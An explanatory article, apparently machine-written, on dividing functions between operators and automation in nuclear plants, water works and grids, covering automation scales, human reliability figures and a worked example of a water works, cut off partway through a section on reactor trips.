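# Levels of Automation in Safety-Critical Infrastructure: Advice, Consent, Full Autonomy and the Automation Paradox

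## Control layers, levels of automation and the automation paradox

People and automatic equipment run power grids, nuclear reactors, water works and chemical plants together. Some of the equipment only measures and displays, while some opens valves, trips breakers or shuts a reactor down before operators can finish reading the alarm. A level of automation describes how a person and a machine divide a single function, such as isolating a leak or holding a tank at its set level. It covers who notices a problem, who decides, who acts, and what happens when the person does nothing. An inspector learns little from hearing a plant called "autonomous", because a plant has many functions at different levels of automation.

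Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have graded this division since the 1970s. Regulators have recently added their own grades for artificial intelligence, which do not closely match the researchers' grades.

### From the sensor to the control room

NIST, the US standards institute, defines operational technology as programmable equipment that senses or changes a physical process, or manages other devices that do. The Purdue model, the usual map of this equipment, arranges it in layers. The bottom layer contains field devices, which are sensors for flow, pressure or temperature and actuators such as pumps and valve motors. Above them are local controllers, small rugged computers that each read a few sensors, apply their logic and drive a few actuators, many times a second. The classic algorithm for these controllers is PID control. To keep a tank at its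 set level, it moves the inlet valve according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The valve moves without human approval, because the adjustments are too frequent for a person to approve each one.

The supervisory layer collects readings from many controllers and displays them in the control room, where operators watch trends, answer alarms, change set points and send commands back down. Site-wide systems in the layer above keep long-term records and support maintenance planning. The company's business network is the top layer.

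The safety system is separate from normal control. Its one task is to bring the plant to a safe state, often shutdown, in which the plant can stay without causing harm. If pressure passes a fixed limit, the safety system acts regardless of what the ordinary controllers are doing. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) of the Halden project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, lists diverse designs, analogue backup and formal methods (mathematical proof that the logic meets its specification) as the traditional ways of making such equipment dependable. The nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in safety systems, and Bye judges these systems unready for AI.

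Machine learning is now used in the other layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with partners in five other countries, describes the uses at each layer. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. At the supervisory layer, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators. Site-wide, models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Large language models, and the agents that use them to take a series of steps on their own, belong mostly to the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

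Bye gives an example from a lower control layer, where a PID controller could not manage the level of a chemical company's tank but a trained machine-learning controller managed it perfectly. Bye would want such a controller confined before a nuclear plant could use it. If it has few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use, and a conventional safety system behind it limits the damage when it fails. The safety claim then rests on the conventional equipment, so engineers have to prove much less about the learned controller.

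Language models enter the control room as advisers. They might reduce a flood of alarms, suggest a diagnosis or help with a procedure. The obstacle is reliability. Bye notes that AI engineers talk of correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. A change in how a language model is used can also bring it into the control loop, even if the model itself stays the same. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. A tool that engineers use to search old event reports is outside this loop, but if it gave live advice to operators it would be inside, and Bye would hold it to the requirements for any other advisory system.

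### One valve, four levels

Suppose a pipe carries ammonia from a storage tank to a process unit. The flow meter at the tank end reads higher than the one at the far end, and pressure is falling. Software classifies these readings as a leak and selects a response, which is to close a motorised valve near the tank.

In advisory operation, the software shows its conclusion and recommendation on a screen. An operator looks at the two meters, perhaps calls someone in the field, and sends the close command if persuaded. The software has no connection to the valve motor.

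In consent-required operation, the software prepares the whole sequence of actions but runs it only after the operator presses the approve button. When closing a valve, for example, the sequence might stop the pump first to prevent a pressure surge. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) treats consent-required operation as the tipping point in its six-level scheme, because the machine first gains authority to act at this level and the operator changes from controller to approver.

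In operation by exception, the software displays a warning that it will close the valve in, for example, thirty seconds, along with a button to cancel the closure. If nobody presses the button, the valve closes.

In fully autonomous operation, the valve closes as soon as the readings meet conditions that engineers set beforehand. The operator may learn of it from an alarm or a log entry. There may still be a way to stop or reverse the action, but the system does not wait for anyone to use it.

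The sensors, the diagnosis and the valve can be identical in all four cases. Consent and exception differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is busy with another alarm, the valve stays open under consent and closes under exception. Leaving it open is worse if the leak is real, because ammonia keeps escaping. Closing it is worse if a flow meter has drifted and there is no leak, because the result is a spurious action, a protective step taken when nothing was wrong. The length of the countdown matters as much as the nominal level of automation. The countdown has to fit within the time available, which runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last point at which anyone can prevent harm, and still give the operator time to check. If checking takes two minutes, a thirty-second veto window is effectively full autonomy, because the system acts before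 the operator can finish.

These terms follow an established nuclear vocabulary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) conducts design reviews using the human-factors guidelines in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020). They contain a five-level scale, which Choi and Kim summarise as manual, shared, operation by consent, operation by exception, and autonomous. Writers on AI governance more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) calls this the crucial distinction. A person in the loop must approve a decision, whereas a supervisor on the loop can override a system that is already operating autonomously. "On the loop" can describe a machine that announces each action and waits thirty seconds, or one that acts at once while somebody watches. A buyer who finds the phrase in a vendor's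 document should ask which one the vendor means.

### Ten levels on one line

The best-known scale of automation came out of work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, arranged the possible relations between a person and a computer in ten levels. In the wording later authors popularized, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it suggests one. At 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. At 7 it acts and then informs the person, at 8 it informs the person only on request, and at 9 only if it decides to. At 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

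Advisory operation covers levels 2 to 4, consent is level 5, exception is level 6, and full autonomy starts at level 7. The numbers only rank the levels. Moving from 5 to 6 means that an operator's silence permits an action it would previously have blocked, while moving from 7 to 8 changes only whether the operator is automatically told about a completed action. The second change still matters in a plant, because an operator who does not know that a valve has closed will misread the instruments downstream of it. Averaging the numbers across several functions, or setting a target such as "one level up by next year", wrongly treats them as measurements.

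Choi and Kim identify a deeper limitation, which is that the scale measures only authority. It therefore cannot describe a system that is highly automated in analysing information but entirely manual in acting on it, as many control rooms are.

### Four stages in place of one number

Sheridan himself helped to fix this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the ammonia pipe, the stages are reading the meters, inferring a leak from the mismatch, choosing which valve to close, and driving the motor. The four advisory-to-autonomous variants above differ only in the last two stages.

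They did this because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They therefore proposed to judge a design first by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria. That order may look odd to a safety engineer, who would probably start with the consequences.

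A single automation rating can hide which tasks are automated, and so which risks a plant faces. At one water works, software reads every sensor, diagnoses faults and recommends a response, and staff operate the valves by hand. At another, staff read the gauges and judge the situation themselves, but a pressure switch closes the inlet valve without anyone's approval. An assessor could rate both as "half automated". The first is exposed to automation bias, in which staff follow the software's advice, or miss problems it fails to report, because they do not check adequately. At the second, a tired person could misread a gauge, or a faulty switch could cut off the supply. A training programme or test plan designed for one would largely miss the other's risks.

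The same objection applies to a label for a whole site. Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure to use different modes of oversight for different functions at the same time. A grid, for instance, might balance load fully automatically, because the response has to come within milliseconds, but require human approval to restore service after a failure. Choi and Kim reach a similar view about reactor control rooms. An earlier reactor-wide scale had placed computer-based procedures (software that replaces the paper instructions operators follow) at one low level, "operator assistance". Choi and Kim found that too coarse and broke such systems down into twenty-two functions. They also merged the first two of the four stages because designers usually automate monitoring and assessment together. This is convenient, but it would hide the difference between the two stages in a plant that has good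 sensors and no diagnostic software.

Four ratings describe a design better than one, but they may not predict how operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by David Kaber, agreed with him that models of this family may not describe operators in complex systems, and that predictions can differ from real-life observations. It seems safest to use the stages to specify who does what, and to test how well operators then perform.

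### The US nuclear regulator's levels

The NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* uses a different set of levels. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, insight, AI helps with optimisation or guidance that would not affect the plant's safety, security and control. At level 2, collaboration, an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets the recommendations and carries them out. At level 3, operation, the algorithm decides and acts under human oversight. At level 4, fully autonomous, it operates, controls and adapts without relying on people. The NRC calls these levels notional and uses them to indicate how much scrutiny an AI system may need, since a system that relies less on people may need more.

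The NRC's levels differ most from the older scales in how they treat machines that follow fixed rules. A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down without human approval when a measurement crosses its limit. It would be at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The NRC gives it as an example of automation rather than autonomy. In an autonomous system, as the NRC uses the term, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The protection system contains no AI, so the NRC's levels put it at 0, even though it is the most independent equipment in the plant. The levels therefore don't work as a general scale of machine authority.

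Sources draw the line between automation and autonomy differently. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023), a set of NRC workshop slides presented four months after the plan, defines autonomy as the ability to respond to situations nobody had programmed or anticipated. A tank controller that engineers train once and then freeze is autonomous under the first definition but probably not under the second.

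The NRC's levels also combine the division of labour between operator and software with the safety significance of the task. Software that advises on pump efficiency is at level 1, and the same software advising on a coolant valve is at level 2, though the operator's role is the same. Dennis's slides handle this better, with safety significance and degree of autonomy as separate characteristics in a list of eight.

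Consent-required operation has no clear place on the scale. Under consent, a person decides and the machine carries out the action, but at level 2 a person carries it out, and at level 3 the machine decides. Operation by exception falls into level 3 along with every other kind of supervised action, so it is hard to tell from the level number whether a system "closes if you agree" or "closes unless you object". The agency's own human-factors guidelines make that distinction, so they are the better reference for writing a procedure.

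There is no sign that the levels will soon become rules. In September 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported that NRC staff had compared nine ways of providing guidance on AI and put new rulemaking among the four less desirable. Searches for the current text may need new terms, because the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page states that, as of October 2026, the agency is replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in its communications, following an executive order.

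Software developers have another scale, which will arrive in plants along with their agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The agent consults an approver only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action, and Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged approver will rubber-stamp its requests. An agent that needs approval for every action belongs much lower, near the operator level. The phrase "a person approves" can therefore describe level 1 or level 4, depending on how often approval is needed.

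| Level | What moves the valve | Sheridan and Verplank | O'Hara and Fleger | NRC | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A person's command, after a recommendation | 2–4 | Shared | 1 or 2, by what the advice affects | Operator |
| Consent-required | The machine, after approval | 5 | Consent | Between 2 and 3 | Operator if every action needs approval, approver if only some do |
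| By exception | The machine, unless a person objects in time | 6 | Exception | 3 | None |
| Fully autonomous | The machine, within set limits | 7–10 | Autonomous | 3 or 4 with AI, 0 with fixed rules | Observer |

Feng and colleagues' most useful point for a plant is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An excellent diagnostic model can stay advisory indefinitely, while a pressure switch with no intelligence can act alone. The level of autonomy alone does not determine the risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) builds on the five roles and puts any agent at the observer level in its highest risk tier. But it also scores twelve other dimensions, including whether anyone can undo the action and how far the harm could spread, and a high score on any one of them puts the agent in the same tier.

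### The automation paradox

All of these arrangements except the last few steps of Sheridan and Verplank's scale depend on a person who can judge what the machine proposes or take over when it fails. The automation paradox is that the more reliable the automation, the less practised its operators are for the rare and difficult cases left to them. When a controller handles a function well for years, operators lose the routine work through which they learned that function, and they are left with the situations its designers failed to foresee. In a takeover, when a person assumes control from the automation, the operator is hampered by skill decay, the loss of a learned ability through lack of use, and by a poor sense of what the plant has been doing in the last few minutes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the argument in 1983, and Bye raises it again for AI, asking whether people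 can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring. Consent-required operation has the same problem, because operators who approve a long run of correct actions learn not to check them closely.

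## Deciding which actions should run without human approval

Consent-required operation and operation by exception both rely on a person who can judge a proposed action in time. For some functions nobody can, and for others a person could but would add little. To identify these functions, engineers compare the time available for each one with the time a person needs. They then weigh the harm of doing nothing against the harm of a spurious action, and consider whether the action is reversible and whether the plant has a safe state to go to.

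### Listing the functions

The list of functions usually comes from the plant's hazard study, in which a team works through the process and asks what could go wrong, why, and what would stop it. Each entry should be narrow enough to have a single deadline. "Manage the chlorine system" is too broad because it covers both stopping a leak and changing an empty cylinder, which can wait until morning. Closing a valve and reopening it are separate functions because a wrong closure and a wrong reopening cause different harm. Whether a function is automated can also depend on the operating mode. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the example of a plant that automates normal running and shutdown but leaves start-up and abnormal conditions to people.

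### Comparing the two times

The time a person needs has three parts, and the chemical industry has fairly definite rules for estimating them. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), written by process-safety consultants for plant engineers, gives one set of these rules.

Detection time runs from when a measurement crosses its limit until somebody notices. It is short when an alarm sounds in a staffed control room. If an operator would find the problem only on a round of the plant made every four hours, Bridges and colleagues count at least four hours. If detection depends on a laboratory sample, they include the time between samples and the time needed to take the sample to the laboratory, analyze it and report the result.

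Decision time is harder to estimate, and they set fixed values for it because they found that analysts disagreed so much. They allow five minutes for an unambiguous alarm in a simple process and ten minutes if the operator has to work out the cause, provided that a written troubleshooting guide is available in both cases. They give no figure for a fault nobody has seen before, and the plant is not allowed to rely on the operator in that case.

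Response time is how long the person takes to carry out the fix once they know what it is. Two senior operators and a process engineer can estimate it, or a supervisor can time it in a drill.

The total should be well under the time available. Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator to finish within half the available time. They also want that half to be more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. The nuclear industry's thirty-minute convention is a cruder rule for the same purpose.

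This comparison overstates the time operators have to respond if it counts from the start of a fault, because they may not see the fault until later. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so the trend may not show until it is beyond control. If a tank leaks, for instance, its level controller opens the inlet valve wider and the level stays normal. Operators see nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. An alarm on the valve's position would warn them before then.

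The estimates also assume the operator has only one problem to deal with. A power failure can set off several alarms at once, and an operator who needs five minutes to think about each of four alarms needs twenty minutes in total.

If a person cannot respond in time, neither advisory nor consent-required operation will work for that function, however good the operators are. Requiring only consent saves the operator the time needed to carry out the action, but not most of the time needed to decide. The designer can try to close the gap by setting the alarm to sound earlier, fitting a bigger buffer tank, or replacing a hand valve with a motorised one. Otherwise the machine has to act without waiting for approval, either by exception, if there is time for a useful countdown in which operators can veto the action, or with full autonomy.

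### Failures that develop within seconds

Bainbridge also considered the extreme case of failures that run their course within a few seconds and without warning, using a pressurised-water reactor as her example. Monitoring the plant closely would not help an operator respond to such a failure, because there would be no earlier signs to notice. These failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one, she writes, "the process should not be built if the costs of failure are unacceptable".

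People tend to omit the second half of that rule when they repeat it. Without it, "too fast for a person" becomes an argument for any available automation, even if it is poor. Bainbridge required the automatic response to be reliable, and she left open the possibility that no arrangement of people and machines is good enough.

For slower failures, she allowed the operator a larger role. Operators can sometimes buy time with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking, but this requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the possible failures to be sure the drills cover them all. If the response needs more separate actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should take some and a highly practised operator the rest. She accepted manual shutdown where the plant can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works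 out what is happening.

### Harm, reversibility and the safe state

When a person has enough time to respond, the decision depends on what they add, which is mainly the ability to recognise a false alarm. Bridges and colleagues give this as the reason to use operators as a protective layer, since an operator can check a suspicious reading and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Approval is therefore most useful where the sensors are imperfect and a spurious action would be expensive, but it adds delay for little benefit if a spurious action would cost almost nothing.

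An action is reversible in practice only if the plant can physically return to its earlier condition and someone would notice a mistake in time for reversing it to help. For example, a machine that sets a chemical dose slightly too low every day is making a reversible error, but if nobody checks the totals until the end of the month, people will have been drinking underdosed water for four weeks.

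Automatic action is much easier to justify when the system has a safe state, because the machine then has only one thing to do and does not need to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge calls automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where shutdown is simple and cheap. She contrasts this with an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop, so somebody or something has to stabilise it. Many infrastructure functions lie between these two cases. A water works can stop pumping, but the town's tanks then begin to empty, so the safe state lasts only hours.

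A person should decide whether to take actions that are hard to reverse and can wait. Automation can still block these actions, as long as it cannot start them. Bridges and colleagues list several devices that do this, including an interlock that checks the pressure before it lets a valve open, which can stop a bad restart. They put the interlock's probability of failing when needed at between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on how it is built.

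Bainbridge identified a weakness in assigning levels function by function. The designer automates whatever can be automated, and the operator "can be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to supporting them. So the next step after assigning the levels is to consider everything left to the operators as a single job and ask whether somebody could do it well.

### Putting numbers on an operator

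For many functions, it is enough to do all of this in words. When the two harms are close, engineers want a probability that the operator will fail, which they get from human reliability analysis. The field's founding text is Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983. Its method is called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

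An analyst using THERP breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing one switch from a row of similar ones. The handbook's tables give a nominal error probability for each step. The analyst adjusts it for stress, training and other local conditions, and accounts for how one mistake makes the next more likely and for any chance to catch the error. THERP treats diagnosis separately, with a curve that relates the probability of failure to the time the crew has. According to the two points Bridges and colleagues cite from this curve, a worker in a nuclear control room has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with at least ten minutes to make it, and a 99% chance with forty.

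Simpler methods followed, including SPAR-H, which Kelly and Boring (2009) teach in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC. SPAR-H starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, then multiplies it by factors for eight conditions. Barely adequate time multiplies the probability by ten, extra time divides it by ten, and the method treats failure as certain if time is inadequate. In their worked example, a crew must restore a plant's cooling water with just enough time (×10), high stress (×2) and high complexity (×5). These factors raise the probability of failure from 0.001 to 0.1.

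These figures have little data behind them. When the NRC reviewed ten of the methods in 2006, it found that a few of THERP's step probabilities had some basis in data, probably extrapolated to nuclear plants, and that the rest were expert judgment, as was the diagnosis curve. The same curve covers all conditions with only a few adjustments, so an obvious pipe break and a confusing instrument fault start from the same estimate. The NRC warned in particular against taking numbers straight from the handbook's tables without the accompanying task analysis, and called such shortcuts invalid. Bridges and colleagues do something close to this when they base a standard decision time of ten minutes in a chemical plant on the nuclear curve, although the figure is probably reasonable.

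The methods also share sources. Kelly and Boring say that SPAR-H's probabilities derive from THERP, and the chemical industry's decision times come partly from the same curve. If three methods all give roughly a one-in-ten chance of failure for ten minutes, the three figures may come from a single estimate.

In one fairly large check against real operators, *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (1995), Gore, Dukelow and colleagues examined results from the simulator examinations that US reactor operators take to keep their licences. Operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1%. The researchers applied a short version of THERP to all the failed tasks and to a random sample of 162. On average, the predicted failure rates were about twice the observed rate. The low predictions were close to right, and most of the excess was in the high ones.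 Operators did tend to fail more often on tasks with higher predicted failure rates.

A factor of two is good for this kind of work. But the study covered individuals who knew they were being examined, carrying out tasks after the diagnosis had been made. It did not test the diagnosis curve, and whether a person can be trusted with a fast function depends on diagnosis.

The NRC now says that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions. Its newer methods describe the task better. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) divides an action into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. But the NRC still took the probabilities for a related method from a panel of experts. It seems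 sensible to assume that any operator failure probability could be wrong by a factor of several, and to check whether the decision would still hold if it were.

### The credit for answering an alarm

Chemical engineers mostly use a coarser tool, layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event would start, multiply by the probability that each independent layer fails, and compare the result with the frequency they will tolerate. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and its only protective layer fails one time in ten, the tank overflows once in a hundred years on average.

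An operator who answers an alarm can be one of those layers, and the customary credit is a failure probability of 0.1. Bridges and colleagues allow it without further calculation if four conditions hold:

- The operator has at least fifteen minutes to detect, diagnose and act.
- Written criteria and instructions say what to do.
- The response does not need several people.
- The operator can see whether the action has worked.

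If any of these fails, the plant has to justify the credit with a calculation or drills. The layer must also be independent. An operator whose own mistake caused the problem gets no credit for correcting it, because the tiredness or confusion behind the mistake is probably still there. An alarm generated by the control system gets no credit if the analysis already counts that system as a layer.

Companies apply this quite differently. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some allow no credit for alarms and others allow a failure probability as low as 0.01. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) asks whether plants that claim the usual credit do enough to ensure the response succeeds 90% of the time.

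A calculation by Bridges and colleagues suggests that many do not. They start from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they think possible, and raise it according to how seldom the operator practises. With one practice a year and everything else as it should be, the error rate is about 0.02, which is easily low enough to earn the credit. However, they mark certain conditions as normal for the process industry, including a procedure that is missing from the field or no more than 75% accurate, which multiplies the error rate by twenty, and slight fatigue, which doubles it. With those two conditions the rate is about 0.9, and the operator earns no credit. The multipliers are adapted from SPAR-H and are no better founded than its other numbers, but it is plausible that an alarm response depends this heavily on the operator's instructions and practice.

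Drills give better evidence. Bridges and colleagues report results from three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. In each drill, a supervisor handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Nobody failed any of the 98 drills, which covered twelve alarms. Average response times were between two and seven minutes, and the limits were between ten and thirty minutes.

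With no failures in 98 tries, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3%, provided the alarms and operators are alike enough to pool. For a single alarm with only five drills, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 45%. The recommended adjustment for the stress of a real event is to double the observed error rate, but this has no effect on a count of zero, so it makes more sense to double the upper bound. That gives 6% for the pooled drills, which is still within the credit. The larger gap is that operators learned of the problem from a card, so they never had to notice the alarm among others at four in the morning. The drills show that an operator who knows there is a problem can fix it in time, but a plant would need other evidence that operators would notice it.

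### An invented water works

The water works below is invented, and so are its numbers. It has five functions to assign:

- isolating a chlorine gas leak, with 1 minute available
- isolating a burst main, with 10 minutes
- correcting a dosing error, with 30 minutes
- scheduling the pumps, with hours available and easy to reverse
- restarting supply after contamination, with hours available and hard to reverse.

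**Chlorine leak.** Even five minutes is too long to wait for a decision, so isolation should be fully autonomous, with the system shutting the valve on the chlorine container. A closed valve is a safe state for the gas, and a spurious closure does little harm because the works holds two hours of disinfected water. Someone must restore disinfection within those two hours. By Bainbridge's harder condition, a works that has houses next to its fence and cannot get a reliable shut-off should not keep chlorine gas on site, and should use a liquid disinfectant instead.

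**Burst main.** The alarm takes about a minute, the operator's decision takes five to ten, and the valve takes four to close without causing a pressure surge. An operator therefore needs ten to fifteen minutes to isolate the main, but only ten are available. Suppose the main bursts 0.1 times a year (once in ten years), an operator fails to isolate it in time with probability 0.5, and an automatic valve fails with probability 0.01. The works would then average 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 bursts a year that are not isolated in time with the operator, and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 with the automatic valve.

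Counting spurious closures makes the choice much closer. Suppose the automatic valve closes needlessly 0.05 times a year, cutting off the town's water each time, and that operators never make this mistake. Automation then prevents 0.049 unisolated bursts a year but causes 0.05 spurious closures, or about one for each unisolated burst it prevents. Full autonomy is the better choice only if an unisolated burst does more harm than a needless loss of supply. That may well be the case if the main runs under a street of houses with basements, but probably not if it runs under a field and the town has a hospital.

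The break-even point is the spurious closure rate divided by the number of unisolated bursts that automation prevents. The automatic valve is worth having only if an unisolated burst is more than that many times as bad as a spurious closure.

| Assumption changed | Unisolated bursts a year, operator | Unisolated bursts a year, automatic | Spurious closures a year | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
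| None | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Operator fails 1 time in 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5.6 |
| Operator always fails | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Main bursts every year | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Automatic valve fails 1 time in 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Spurious closure every two years | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Two meters must agree | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

The automatic valve's reliability has little effect on the break-even, which moves only from 1.0 to 1.25 if the valve is ten times more likely to fail. This is reassuring, because many plants don't maintain their equipment carefully enough to achieve a failure probability of 0.01. The spurious closure rate matters far more. The last row assumes that the valve closes only when two separate meters both indicate a burst, which cuts spurious closures to a tenth but doubles the chance of missing a real burst. This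 trade is so favourable that the works should consider a second meter before debating the level of automation any further.

The operator's failure probability is the other number worth estimating more precisely, and the works can measure part of it with drills that take about fifteen minutes each. Thirty drills without a failure would put the failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, or below about 20% if the limit is doubled to allow for stress.

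With the original single meter, operation by exception does better than either alternative over a wide range of assumptions about how bad a burst is relative to a spurious closure. Suppose the system announces each closure and waits three minutes before acting. With one minute to detect the burst and four to close the valve, the total is eight minutes, which is within the time available. If operators cancel half of the spurious closures and wrongly cancel one real one in fifty, the works has about 0.003 unisolated bursts and 0.025 spurious closures a year. This is better than leaving the job to the operator if an unisolated burst is at least half as bad as a spurious closure, and better than full autonomy if it is less than about thirteen times as bad. If nobody is at the desk, the valve closes anyway and the figures are those of full autonomy. The arrangement would fail if operators got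 into the habit of cancelling. On these numbers one announcement in three is false, which operators would probably tolerate. With a spurious closure every two years, five in six would be false, and most operators would soon start cancelling by habit.

**Dosing error.** The operator has fifteen minutes to respond, half of the thirty available. An alarm from an online analyser takes one minute, the decision ten, and a correction from the control room three, so the response takes fourteen minutes and is just fast enough. It is too slow if the operator has to walk ten minutes to the dosing building, or if the only evidence is a laboratory sample every four hours. Human approval is useful here because when an analyser drifts, an automatic "correction" creates the error it was meant to fix. Consent-required operation therefore suits this function, with the new dose ready for approval. A separate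 function should stop the dosing pump without approval when the dose reaches a hard limit, in case the operator does not respond.

The pump scheduler can be fully autonomous as long as it keeps the tanks between fixed levels and someone checks the energy bill. There is ample time for a person to approve each schedule, but a poor one only wastes some electricity until the next one corrects it. The works might change pumps twenty times a day, which would require over seven thousand approvals a year, and operators would end up giving them without reading the schedules.

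Automation should stay advisory when restarting a town's water supply after contamination. Waiting is unpleasant but safe while tankers supply the town, whereas a wrong restart sends contaminated water into homes across the town. The software can collect test results and recommend an order for flushing the pipes, but people should decide when to restart, and they should open the valves in stages. An interlock should keep the outlet shut until clean test results are on file.

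The works may want a second person to check the decision, but this catches fewer problems than it might seem. If each person misses a problem one time in ten, two independent people would both miss it one time in a hundred. SPAR-H, as Kelly and Boring teach it, assumes that the two are not independent. If the second person is on the same crew, in the same room, and checks a few minutes later, the method gives the second check no value. If the second person is from a different crew and checks at about the same time, both miss the problem about 2.3 times in a hundred. The second person should therefore come from outside the shift and preferably check later.

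| Function | Time available | Time a person needs | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate chlorine leak | 1 minute | Over 5 minutes | Fully autonomous |
| Isolate burst main | 10 minutes | 10–15 minutes | By exception, three-minute countdown |
| Correct dosing error | 30 minutes | 14 minutes from the control room | Consent-required, with an automatic stop at a hard limit |
| Schedule pumps | Hours | Minutes | Fully autonomous within tank limits |
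| Restart after contamination | Hours | Hours, including tests | Advisory, with an interlock |

Overall, this leaves the operators with an occasional dosing correction to approve, a burst-main countdown about once in seven years, and a restart that many of them will never see. They have probably never faced a real countdown, so unless the works runs drills, it has no grounds for assuming that they would catch half of the spurious closures.

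## Where nuclear plants and power grids draw the line

Nuclear plants and power grids let machines act without human approval long before anyone wrote a scale of automation levels. Engineers chose which actions to automate partly by comparing times, as at the water works above, and partly in response to accidents. The two industries made different choices, mainly because a reactor can usually shut down without hurting anyone, whereas a grid does harm whenever it disconnects people.

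### The reactor trip

A reactor's most important automatic action is the trip, a sudden shutdown in which control rods enter the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. Several separate sensors, often four, measure each important quantity, such as pressure or neutron level. When two of the four readings pass a fixed limit, the protection system opens the breakers that feed the magnets, and the rods fall in within two or three seconds. Because the system needs only two of the four readings, but more than one, a single faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. The rods also fall if the magnets lose power for any other reason.

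Operators can also trip the reactor with a manual switch. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the breakers failed to open on an automatic signal, and an operator tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. The switch worked because it also energised a second release mechanism in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The NRC then required plants to connect the automatic signal to both mechanisms.

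A trip stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. This decay heat is about 6% or 7% of full power at first and about 0.5% after a day, or roughly 200 MW and then 15 MW for a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat. A shut-down reactor is therefore safe only while something removes this heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the three operating reactors tripped when the earthquake struck, and their cores melted after the tsunami disabled the cooling.

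### Thirty minutes without an operator

Designers have more choice over the cooling that follows a trip, because it can involve many pumps and valves over many hours. The usual convention is that the plant should need no operator action for roughly the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, for example, expects automatic or passive equipment to cover this period and expects designers to justify any earlier action their design requires. The convention gives the crew time to work through the alarms and diagnose the problem before the plant needs them to act.

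It restricts only what a safety analysis may assume. Operators may act sooner, and their procedures usually have them start at once by checking that the automatic actions have happened.

Under the US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, the analyst instead calculates a time for each action. The American Nuclear Society first issued the standard in 1984 and revised it in 2019. Much as in the chemical industry's method, the analyst adds the time for diagnosis to the time for action and compares the total with the time available. The time for action grows with the number of controls the crew has to operate.

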